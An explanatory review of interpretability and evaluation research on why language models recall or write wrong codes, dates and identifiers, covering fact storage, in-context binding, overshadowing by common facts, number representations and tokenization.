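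*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the subject's vector already contains the answers about that subject and the MLP only selects the one that matches the relation.

The experiment used random facts about 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Within a relation, no two subjects had the same answer, unlike towns, many of which are in the same country. Answers were shared only across relations. All the relations drew on the same pool of answers, so the answer to one question about a subject could also be the answer to a different question about another subject.

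With N subjects and R relations, the researchers prove that a transformer with one layer can store all the facts if its vectors have

d = 6R log₂ N + 1

dimensions. Each possible answer gets a string of 6 log₂ N numbers, all of them 1 or −1, and no two strings are too similar. The subject's vector consists of the strings for its R answers, one after another. The extra dimension holds the number of the relation, and the MLP cancels every string except the one for that relation.

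For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives a length of 1,153 dimensions for each vector. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. Every subject needs its own vector, so total storage still grows with the number of facts, and the storage limits still apply. The logarithm reflects the information in each answer, as it did for HPO codes.

In practice, training produced more compact solutions. Models with 128 dimensions learned all the facts perfectly, even with 16 relations. When the researchers fixed the subjects' vectors at random values, the rest of the network had to store the facts, and the models needed at least 512 dimensions for 16 relations.

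The researchers also replaced the subjects' vectors in a trained model with new ones that encoded different facts. Without further training, the model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. Its MLP had evidently learned a general way to select facts from a subject's vector rather than a list of facts.

The theory predicts three kinds of mistakes when a model has too few dimensions. The model might give the answer to a different question about the same subject, the answer for a subject with a similar vector, or an answer whose vector is similar to the right answer's. In models with 24 to 48 dimensions, 84–89% of errors were of these kinds.

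| Dimensions | Questions answered correctly | Errors: another fact about the same subject | Errors: a similar subject's answer | Errors: an answer similar to the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Expected by chance | | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

When the model with 48 dimensions was wrong, the right answer still typically ranked third out of 4,096. But in nearly all of the predicted errors, the model had the right subject and gave the answer to a different question about it. For ataxia, this would be like giving the MeSH code D001259 when the user wanted the HPO code. The different formats of real codes should prevent many such mistakes, but the answers in the experiment had no format to show which relation they belonged to.

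Only about 3% of the wrong answers belonged to a similar subject, like the town's postcode in the illustration. This is more than ten times the chance rate, but it is little evidence that similar subjects cause most wrong codes. The experiment may understate their influence, since its facts were random and no two subjects were alike in the way that two movement disorders are. In Shen and colleagues' test on real facts, GPT-4o often confused related entities.

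### Answers that belong to only one subject

The paper's appendix covers a case that seems closer to codes, where each answer belongs to one subject and one relation. Surprisingly, this case needs fewer dimensions, 6 log₂(NR). For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 96 instead of 1,153.

Unique answers are easier to look up here because the network can make each answer's vector the sum of the subject's and the relation's vectors. It can then find the answer by adding those two vectors, without having to store a list of answers in the subject's vector.

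This works only if every answer is a single token that appears nowhere else. HP:0001251, the code for ataxia, consists of tokens such as 000 and 125, which also appear in many other codes and in ordinary numbers, so a model cannot reserve the vector of 125 for ataxia. Ravfogel and colleagues' theorems therefore don't cover codes, even though codes otherwise resemble random facts with a separate answer for each subject. Answers of several tokens may also need more layers.

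### What researchers have tested

Nearly all of this research used short answers, and most of the tests on ordinary language models used answers that many subjects share, such as cities, languages and sports. Geva and colleagues and Choe and colleagues took their facts from a collection that Meng and colleagues built. Of the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested, two had years as answers and none had codes.

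Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for answers in the subject vectors of five ordinary language models. Their questions included the heights of buildings, the running times of films and the file extensions of programming languages. They report averages over all the questions in a category, so the results for numeric answers can't be seen separately. In another test, on facts from Wikipedia, a simple linear readout found the right language about 85% of the time, but the right place of birth only 30–40% of the time.

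Most of these experiments also judged an answer only by its first token, which can be misleading. OLMo's answer to where someone studied often began with "University", and Rohweder and colleagues' test counted this as a match whichever university it was. For the birth years of American presidents, their formula at first seemed to match the model's answers 100% of the time. But the tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, 174 and 3, so only the space was being compared. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the score to 74%, and the test still covered only the first three digits, which give the decade but not the year.

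The same test would be almost useless for HPO codes because so many of them begin with 000. To see how a model looks up the code for ataxia, researchers would have to trace each token separately, including the final 1.

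## How one item's value gets attached to another

A wrong code can suggest how a lookup failed, even when nobody can follow the model's internal steps. If a model gives the code for a similar medical sign instead of the one for ataxia, it has probably mixed up two stored pairs of signs and codes. If the number it writes isn't assigned to anything, it has more likely strung together plausible digits.

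Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) collected such errors in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*. They gave four models the names of concepts from four vocabularies and asked for the codes. The concepts were 42,854 Gene Ontology terms, 15,543 terms from Uberon (a vocabulary of animal anatomy), 11,494 of the shorter ICD-10 codes and a sample of 30,000 Wikidata entries.

| Codes right | Pythia 12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
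|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Uberon | 0.0% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| ICD-10 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% |
| Wikidata | 0.0% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

To estimate how often each pair appeared in the models' training data, the researchers searched Google for pages that contained both the name and the code. This measures exposure more closely than the separate counts of names and codes that Hier and colleagues used. They then sorted the terms into 50 groups, from the rarest pairs to the most common. GPT-4's accuracy rose with frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10. In some of the most common Gene Ontology groups, it got every code right. Averaging over groups hides the differences between individual terms, so the correlation for single codes would be lower.

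Born and colleagues' results are compatible with this, though they seem to contradict it. In their SNOMED CT test, the correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models made up a code for it was only −0.04. But they measured how common a concept was by how often it came up in 100,000 hospital discharge notes, which is a poor guide to how often its code appears next to its name on the web.

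### Real codes in the wrong place

Most of GPT-4's wrong codes were real codes for something else.

| GPT-4's wrong codes | Share that do not exist | Word overlap between the two names |
|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 7.6% | 0.34 |
| Uberon | 15.9% | 0.03 |
| ICD-10 | 30.2% | 0.01 |
| Wikidata | 15.1% | 0.01 |

The last column shows how much the name in the question overlaps with the name that the wrong code belongs to. The overlap is the number of words the names share divided by the number of distinct words across the two names. For example, "heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share two of four distinct words, so their overlap is 0.5.

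As with HPO codes, a wrong answer that is a real code is weak evidence of a stored pair, because a model can produce many real codes by guessing within ranges where many numbers are in use. The overlap between names is better evidence that GPT-4 mixed up stored pairs. Even unrelated Gene Ontology terms share some words, because their names use stock phrases such as "regulation of", but GPT-4's overlap of 0.34 is more than twice the 0.15 of Pythia, the weakest model. GPT-4's wrong codes were much less similar to the right ones in their digits. Correcting a wrong Gene Ontology code took an average of 3.8 single-character changes, so the typical error was not a slip in the last digit.

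Outside the Gene Ontology, the names had almost no words in common. This is puzzling for ICD-10, because Soroush and colleagues found that many of GPT-4's wrong codes belonged to similar conditions. Counting shared words misses some similarities, such as the one between "stroke" and "cerebral infarction". The wrong ICD-10 codes also differed from the right ones by 5.4 characters on average, about the full length of a short code, so differences in format may have distorted the comparison.

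Newer models also produce more real but misplaced codes than invented ones. In one part of their test, Born and colleagues marked every phrase that needed a code, so the models only had to supply the code from memory. The table is derived from the models' error rates.

| | Code does not exist | Real code, but not the reference code | Reference code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 56% | 30% |
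| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 41% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | 39% |

The middle column probably overstates the errors. The reference codes came partly from the company's own software, and a code slightly broader or narrower than the reference can be defensible. The first column needs care too, because some of the codes missing from the current US release are real codes that have been retired or come from another edition, such as the British one.

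References to papers show the same mixture. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 false references that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In four of them, the main fault was a working identifier attached to the wrong paper. Another 29 combined this fault with a different one, such as an invented title. One reference, to "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", gave the number of a real preprint with a different title and different authors. All 100 had got past the reviewers, so working links may be more common among them than among false references in general.

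One of these false references had already appeared, word for word, in an early version of someone else's paper. Ansari suggests that the model learned it there. If so, the model accurately recalled an error in its training text.

Researchers can also mistake a real identifier for an invented one. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of references in survey papers about AI, counted 154 citations with broken links as hallucinated identifiers. The corrected version reports that in 116 of them, the software had run the DOI together with the text that followed it in the PDF, and in another 33 it had cut the identifier short.

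### Keeping pairs together in a prompt

A model can also attach a value to the wrong item when every value is in front of it. Suppose a user pastes this invented table and asks for Baker's record number:

| Patient | Record number |
|---|---|
| Adams | 40712 |
| Baker | 58306 |
| Clark | 27194 |

The model has to keep each of these numbers attached to the right patient, which researchers call binding. It doesn't have to remember any of the numbers.

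Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with prompts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that LLaMA 30B marks the members of each pair with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. For the k-th pair, with name e and value a:

vector for the name = f(e) + b(k)

vector for the value = g(a) + b′(k)

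The tags b(k) and b′(k) depend on the pair's index k, not on its contents. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the value whose tag matches Bob's. In the patient table, Baker and 58306 would carry the tags for the second row.

To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then added or subtracted it to swap the tags.

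| Change to the model's vectors | Right answers about the first name | Right answers about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the tags on the values | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the tags on the names | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model match Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping both sets restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the direction of the tags mattered. Swapping the positions of the two names, or of the two countries, without changing their tags made little difference.

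If this account is right, similar tags should cause mix-ups. When the researchers gave two pairs nearly identical tags, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between two answers. A model could therefore read both patients' numbers correctly and still give Adams's number as Baker's.

Tags seem to work similarly across tasks, and more reliably in larger models. With three pairs in the prompt, tags taken from questions about fruits gave 80% accuracy on questions about capitals. Tags from a task with values several tokens long gave only 47%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Record numbers and HPO codes are also several tokens long, so the results for one-word values may not carry over to them.

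### Longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to twenty groups, such as people and the drinks they love. They found that the models combine three signals:

- a positional signal, which points to a place in the list, such as the tenth row;
- a lexical signal, which points to the row containing the name in the question;
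- a reflexive signal, which points directly to the answer itself.

In an ordinary prompt, all three signals point to the same row. To separate them, the researchers ran a model on a second prompt with the groups rearranged, then copied its internal vector at the last position into the first run, so that each signal pointed to a different answer.

With twenty groups, the positional signal was sharp at the two ends of the list and blurred in the middle. In the middle of the list, it decided only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and many of the others came from nearby groups. The researchers summarised the combination in a formula for the score of row i:

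score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the rows that the three signals point to, and each w is a weight. N is a bell curve whose width σ varies with position in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 for the row it refers to and 0 for every other row. The formula's predictions matched Gemma's with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only a sharp positional signal scored about 0.44, slightly worse than treating every row as equally likely.

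Now suppose the patient table has twenty rows and the user asks about the patient in row 10. With invented weights, and leaving out the reflexive signal, the scores might be:

| Row | Positional signal | Lexical signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The patient's name is enough to identify the right row. But if the lexical signal drops to 0.1, row 10 leads the adjacent rows by only 1.1 to 0.8, and the model could easily write the record number of the patient above or below.

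Long prompts seem to push models in this direction. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma's positional signal also nearly vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

The reflexive signal matters most when the question is reversed, as in "Which patient has number 58306?" The model can attend only to earlier text, so when it processes "Baker", it cannot yet add anything about the number that follows. To answer, it first has to use the number to find a pointer to the name, then use that pointer to retrieve the name.

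### From the prompt to the weights

All these experiments use pairs given in the prompt. A user who asks for the HPO code for ataxia supplies one name and no list, so the model has no rows to tag. Feng and Steinhardt themselves distinguish binding in a prompt, which happens in the vectors the model computes as it reads, from recalling a fact, which depends on the weights. Applying their results to stored codes is therefore an inference.

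The main argument for linking lookup in a prompt with recall from memory is that both depend on similarity. Tags that are too similar cause mix-ups in a prompt, and overlapping keys can cause interference between stored facts. The errors can also look the same, since a wrong record number from the table and a wrong Gene Ontology code are both usually real values that belong to another item. The two problems may also combine when a model lists ten signs and their codes from memory, because its earlier lines become part of its prompt and it has to keep them apart.

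But the two kinds of error involve different items. When models rely on the positional signal, they confuse neighbours in a list, such as Adams and Baker, even if the two have nothing else in common. GPT-4's Gene Ontology errors tended to involve terms with similar names. Stored facts also have no obvious counterpart to the order of rows in a table. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with random facts, similar subjects accounted for few of the errors.

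### Common facts that crowd out rarer ones

Experiments on facts that models learned in training give more direct evidence. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a common fact can displace a rarer one even when the training text contains no false statements.

In one version, they trained models on invented events. Five of the events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and all the questions had the same wording apart from the event. If the model then answered "Dubai" when asked about the Istanbul event, the common answer had overshadowed the rare one. The researchers measured this with a ratio:

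R = (how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question) / (how often it gives the common answer where that answer is right)

They also trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which let them control three quantities:

- P, the number of statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one, from 2 to 100;
- L, the length of the whole question divided by the length of the part that sets it apart, from 1 to 100;
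- S, the size of the model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each. For popularity, the formula is

R = α log(P / P_c),

where α and P_c are constants, and the formulas for L and S have the same form. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much overshadowing as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Curves fitted to the random tokens predicted the error rates of models trained on the invented facts with an average error of 8%.

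The effect of length could matter for codes. For example, questions about the codes for truncal ataxia and limb ataxia differ in a single word. If that word is one token in a question of ten, L is 10, and the model has little to distinguish the questions by. In a similar case, Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", and it named Kaplan, an author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. A model could attach the wrong DOI to a paper in the same way.

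The rare answer is sometimes still available inside the model. The researchers hid the distinctive word in a question, recorded which answers the model then favoured, and subtracted that preference:

adjusted score of y = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question with the word hidden)

This method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on questions about when events took place from 41% to 65%. The gain is hard to explain unless the model had already stored many of the answers it had failed to give.

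In these experiments, the common statements all had the same answer, so the model could learn a default, such as that events happen in Dubai. A lookup of HPO codes offers no such default, because no two terms share a code. The results are therefore better evidence that a model might repeat one familiar code for many terms than that it might swap the codes of two particular terms.

### Popular wrong answers

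If models replace rare facts with common ones, their wrong answers should tend to be better known than the right ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Popular but Wrong* for film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces. They measured popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover a person or place. Between 40% and 70% of the wrong answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were more popular than the right ones, depending on the topic. For five other models, the range was 44% to 79%.

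These figures sound more striking than they are. If wrong answers were no more popular on average than right ones, they would still be the more popular of the two about half the time. The typical popularity of ChatGPT's answers, where it was wrong, shows the difference between topics better:

| Topic | Accuracy | Median popularity of the right answer | Median popularity of ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
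| Directors | 94% | 21 | 5 |
| Performers | 72% | 31.5 | 39 |
| Birthplaces | 35% | 75 | 186 |

ChatGPT replaced directors with less famous people, and it clearly favoured well-known answers only for birthplaces. Its 8,667 wrong birthplaces included only about 1,150 different places. A big city is a reasonable guess when a model has learned little about a player, because many players come from big cities. Larger models also favoured well-known places. In the Qwen 2.5 family, 73% of wrong birthplaces were more popular than the right ones with 7 billion parameters, and 79% with 32 billion.

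Between 20% and 40% of ChatGPT's wrong answers appeared alongside the subject in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did. Some of these were also among the popular wrong answers. Ni and colleagues suggest that the model might name a film's producer when asked for its director, which would confuse two facts about the same film rather than facts about two films.

Bombieri and colleagues looked for a similar preference among codes. Each of the four models repeatedly gave the same codes for different terms. Pythia wrote only 30 different codes for the 15,543 Uberon terms. Nearly all the real Uberon codes are missing from PubMed, one of the sources of Pythia's training text. GPT-4 wrote 12,308 different codes for the 42,854 Gene Ontology terms, so it used each code about 3.5 times on average.

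The researchers checked whether the 500 codes each model repeated most came from the common groups more often than chance would predict. On the Gene Ontology, Pythia, Gemini and GPT-3.5 strongly favoured common codes, but GPT-4 did not. On ICD-10, only Pythia and Gemini did. GPT-4, the strongest model, favoured common codes least, although Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models. The four models differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison isn't clean, but it counts against popularity as a general explanation for wrong codes.

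For many rare terms, there may be no single rival code at all. Bombieri and colleagues asked three of the models, without GPT-4, for the same 1,000 codes in each vocabulary at eleven settings of randomness, from none to fairly high. They scored the stability of the answers as

1 − (U − 1)/(M − 1),

where M is the number of attempts and U the number of different answers. A term scores 1 if the model always gives the same code and 0 if it never repeats one. GPT-3.5 scored close to 1 on the most common Gene Ontology terms and was nearly always right about them. On rare terms, its answers changed much more from one setting to the next, and in the rarest group none of its attempts was right. If the model had firmly stored the wrong code for a term, it should have given that same code nearly every time.

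## How numbers are represented, split into tokens and written out

GPT-3.5's codes for rare terms changed from one attempt to the next. To write HP:0001251, the code for ataxia, a model has to represent the number internally, work with the pieces its tokenizer cuts the digits into, and write those pieces in order without going back. A weakness at any of these steps could produce a wrong answer even when the model has stored the code correctly.

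### A direction for larger and smaller numbers

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for facts such as birth years inside Llama 2 13B. For each of six properties, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places. They then fitted a regression to predict the model's answer from its vector at the last token of each name, roughly a third of the way through the layers. The vector has 5,120 dimensions, but seven combinations of them predicted the answers about birth years with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For elevation, the R² was only 0.43.

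To see whether the model uses this information, the researchers altered it. They took a direction u that the regression had found and added a multiple of it to the model's vectors at and around the name:

new vector = old vector + αu.

Without any change, the model correctly answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Along one of the directions, its answer changed as follows:

| α | Model's answer |
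|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1957 |
| 0.6 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 2012 |

The answers rose with α, but in jumps. In a similar test on the population of Zittau, a German town, the answer went from 40,000 to 10 million in one step. It later reached 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, familiar figures for the populations of China and the world. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the jumps come partly from such common numbers and partly from tokenization.

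A push along the birth year direction also changed other answers, such as the person's year of death. On average, the rank correlation between α and the answer was 0.85 for the property the researchers targeted and 0.58 for the others. Some of these changes are reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that different properties may also share a general signal that runs from small to large.

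Such a signal could explain why wrong dates are often close to the right ones. If the birth years have a standard deviation of 50 years, an R² of 0.91 leaves a typical error of 50 × √(1 − 0.91) = 15 years. A model relying only on this signal would put Popper in the right era but usually miss the year. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports similar imprecision in comparing two numbers written in different notations. GPT-4.1 was right more than 92% of the time and erred most often when the two numbers were close together.

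Many wrong dates don't fit this explanation, though. ChatGPT's wrong birthdays for Mark Bils all had the right year, but a coarse signal should have blurred the year too. When GPT-4o confused one date with another, such as a date of birth with a date of death, the date it gave was exact but belonged to a different event.

A general signal for size could plausibly explain wrong doses too, but this is untested. If it does, a wrong dose should usually be a common strength near the right one, such as 250 mg instead of 500 mg. But a model that has learned the usual range for a drug would make the same mistake without a general signal for size. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by shifting a drug's vector along a direction found for some other quantity and checking whether the dose changes.

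A signal for a number's size does not help a model produce the right HPO code, because the digits in the code for a sign such as ataxia do not represent a quantity.

### Reading exact numbers from a model

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a more precise encoding in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained probes, simple programs that try to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal vectors. The probes could not recover a whole number directly, but they accurately recovered each of its decimal digits. The ten possible values of each digit lie around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

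If models handle digits separately, their wrong answers should share most of their digits with the right answer but may be far from it in value. For example, a model might write 942 where the answer is 642, which has one wrong digit but is 300 too high. Levy and Geva report that models often make such mistakes on simple numerical tasks.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that when gemini-3.7-flash counted items in long lists, its total was often exactly 100 too low. This accounted for 32 of its 47 errors when it wrote ordinary numerals, 31 of 62 when it wrote number words, and 42 of 58 when it put spaces between the digits. Since the error appears in all three formats, it probably doesn't come from how the tokenizer splits the number.

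Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues showed in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) that models also represent whole numbers precisely. They studied Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, and examined each token's embedding, the vector the model assigns to it before the first layer.

Kadlčík and colleagues built a probe to detect wave patterns in number embeddings, whereas earlier probes were mostly designed to detect a straight line from small numbers to large ones. A simplified picture is a clock with three hands that go round once every 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers. The fastest hand gives the last digit, and the three together identify any number up to 999. In almost every model, the probe identified numbers left out of its training with nearly perfect accuracy. Its accuracy fell to zero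 when the researchers shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, so it was not simply memorizing which embedding went with which number.

In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe decoded only 0, 4, 977 and 999 incorrectly. The researchers adjusted these four numbers' embeddings to fit the pattern, which cut the model's error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. The probe failed on OLMo 2 32B, but that model still got 99.95% of additions right, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a model lacks the information.

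Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the test to later layers and to numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical records. Their probes read most numbers correctly at almost every layer. When a number spanned several tokens, they could read its second-to-last token from the vector at its last token 99% of the time in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and the fifth token back was almost unreadable.

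Llama 3 splits the digits of HP:0001251 into three tokens, which is within that limit, but a long DOI exceeds it. The model can still use attention to look back at earlier tokens, so it doesn't lose a long identifier when the last vector no longer fully encodes it.

A model can have the right number internally and write a different one. A probe could read the correct result at some layer in 26% of the multiplications a model got wrong and 94% of the divisions. The probe may do some of the calculation itself, but Štefánik and colleagues corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors by pushing the model's vectors towards the right result. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also reports that probes can detect from a model's internal vectors whether its answer to a sum is correct.

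These experiments show that even small models can represent 125 exactly and distinguish it from 124, although the numbers came from a prompt or a calculation rather than from codes recalled from memory. When such a model writes the wrong code for ataxia, it is therefore more likely to have selected the wrong number than to have failed to represent the right one.

### How tokenizers split dates, codes and DOIs

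Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and merges the most frequent pair into a new token, many thousands of times over. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these merges follow how often the pieces occur in text, not the logic of numbers. Many newer tokenizers therefore have special rules for digits. Llama 3 splits them into groups of three from the left, and Qwen 2.5 makes every digit a separate token.

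The table applies these rules to a date in American order without separators, the HPO code for ataxia, and the DOI of a 2020 *Nature* article about NumPy, a software library.

| String | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10271606 (27 October 1606) | 102 · 716 · 06 | 8 tokens, one per digit |
| 0001251 (ataxia) | 000 · 125 · 1 | 7 tokens, one per digit |
| 10.1038/s41586-020-2649-2 | 10 · . · 103 · 8 · /s · 415 · 86 · - · 020 · - · 264 · 9 · - · 2 | 24 tokens |

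Llama 3 splits the date awkwardly, with the month and the first digit of the day in one token, and the second digit of the day and the start of the year in the next. In the DOI, it separates the 8 from the rest of the publisher's number, 1038.

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, tested whether such splits cause mistakes. They wrote 6,500 questions that present dates in various formats, and scored how badly each tokenizer breaks up a date:

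F = 0.10 × split + 0.10 × lost + 0.05 × (N − N₀) + 0.30 × θ.

Here "split" is 1 if the tokenizer cuts through a day, month or year, and "lost" is 1 if it loses the separators, such as slashes. N is the number of tokens, N₀ is the number in an ideal split, and θ rises from 0 to 1 as the tokens overlap less with the ideal ones. The ideal split of 10271606 is 10 · 27 · 1606. Llama 3 also produces three tokens, but it cuts through the parts of the date and none of its tokens match the ideal ones, so its score is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

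Across six models and four historical periods, accuracy was lower where fragmentation was higher, with a correlation of −0.61. Accuracy on uncommon dates, such as historical and future ones, was up to 10 points lower. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by period, with the average fragmentation for the GPT-4o and Llama 3 tokenizers.

| Date in the question | Fragmentation, GPT-4o | Fragmentation, Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini's accuracy |
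|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 61.7% |
| 2000–2009 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 67.9% |
| 2010–2025 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 70.5% |
| After 2025 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 58.2% |

Fragmentation can't explain all of this. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 6 points between the first two periods, while fragmentation hardly changed. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose and fell in the same way, although its tokenizer splits dates from all four periods almost alike. Recent dates are also more common in training text, which could explain the pattern even if tokenization had no effect.

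Comparisons between models also weaken the case that fragmentation lowers accuracy. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 57% across the tasks and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50%, even though Qwen's tokenizer fragments dates almost twice as much. The two models differ in many other ways, but fragmentation evidently did not determine which one scored higher.

Models can also put the pieces of a split date back together. Bhatia and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of four Qwen models to recognise whether two differently written dates were the same. For dates before 2010, accuracy reached 80% at layer 12 of the smallest model and at layer 4 of the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. Oddly, the largest model needed 17 layers for dates from 2010 to 2025, although the tokenizer fragments those slightly less.

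### When fragmentation matters

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in five languages, with 15,000 questions and 20 models. On date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. Hausa is much rarer in training text than English, and tokenizers break up its month names as well as its numbers. Gemma 3, for example, splits "Oktoba" into O · kt · oba.

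Accuracy in English, German and Chinese correlated more strongly with how closely the years followed a line in the model's internal vectors. This line resembles the birth year direction in Llama 2. The researchers warn that their results are correlations and that two languages can't represent every language with little training text.

HPO codes differ from Hausa dates, though both are rare in training text. The tokens 000, 125 and 1 are all common in English text, and only their combination with the word "ataxia" is rare. A tokenizer that kept the code in one piece would not make that combination more frequent.

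Both date studies also tested reasoning rather than recall. A typical question asks which date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. The model has to identify the day, month and year before it can calculate, so a bad split makes the question harder. To recall the code for ataxia, a model doesn't need to treat 125 as a quantity or work out its place in a larger number. The tokenizer always splits the code the same way, so the model only has to learn the sequence 000, 125, 1.

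Models also perform surprisingly well on text split in ways they weren't trained on. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the words in prompts into smaller tokens than the tokenizer normally would, either at random or into single characters. The table shows the results for two models on two sets of factual questions, and the average share of their normal performance they kept across 20 tests.

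| Model and test | Normal tokens | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 70.0% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, WikidataQA | 81.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, share kept across 20 tests | | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 76.6% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WikidataQA | 78.6% | 66.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, share kept across 20 tests | | 87.7% | 79.4% |

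The losses are not trivial, especially for Llama, but they are small given that the experiment replaced most of the model's familiar tokens, which ordinary users never do. Only the question was altered, and the models wrote their answers in normal tokens, so the experiment tested how well a model can look up a fact from an oddly split name. It did not test how well a model can write an oddly split code.

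How digits are split into tokens matters more in arithmetic than in HPO codes, which have no thousands or millions to line up. Llama 3.1 normally splits 1000000 into 100 · 000 · 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as in 1 · 000 · 000, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Grouping from the right helps with addition because the last token always holds the units, the one before it the thousands, and the one before that the millions.

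### The leading zeros

Hier and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were more likely to get an HPO code right if it began with 000, even in a regression that controlled for the number of papers and annotations. The variety of characters in the code made little difference. The researchers suggest that tokenizers may cut the codes into predictable chunks.

Their results for the Gene Ontology count against this explanation, because an effect caused by the tokenizer should appear in both vocabularies. About 16% of the GO codes in the study also begin with 000, and the same tokenizers split them in the same way. For example, the code for the nucleus, GO:0005634, becomes 000 · 563 · 4. Yet leading zeros had a negligible effect for GO codes.

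It seems more likely that 000 marks the familiar part of the HPO. Seizure, ataxia, tremor, ptosis, hypertension and diabetes mellitus all have codes that begin with 000. The regression measured exposure only by annotations and papers in a single archive, which leave out textbooks, most websites and many databases. If the 000 codes are also more common in those sources, the regression would attribute an effect of exposure to the zeros. A few terms also had most of the annotations, and the regression apparently used raw counts rather than their logarithms, so it may have captured even the measured exposure poorly.

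Alternatively, the models may write 000 by default because it is the most common beginning. That would give the right beginning for ataxia but would make the code for "Severity", HP:0012824, wrong even if the model had stored the remaining digits. It could also explain some of the difference between the two vocabularies, since the share of codes that begin with 000 is about twice as large in HPO as in GO. An easy test would be to count how often the wrong answers for other terms begin with 000, but Hier and colleagues don't report that figure.

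### Writing from left to right

Even a small error rate adds up over a long code. If a model gets each digit right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all seven digits right

0.95⁷ ≈ 70%

of the time. This figure depends on the assumption of independence.

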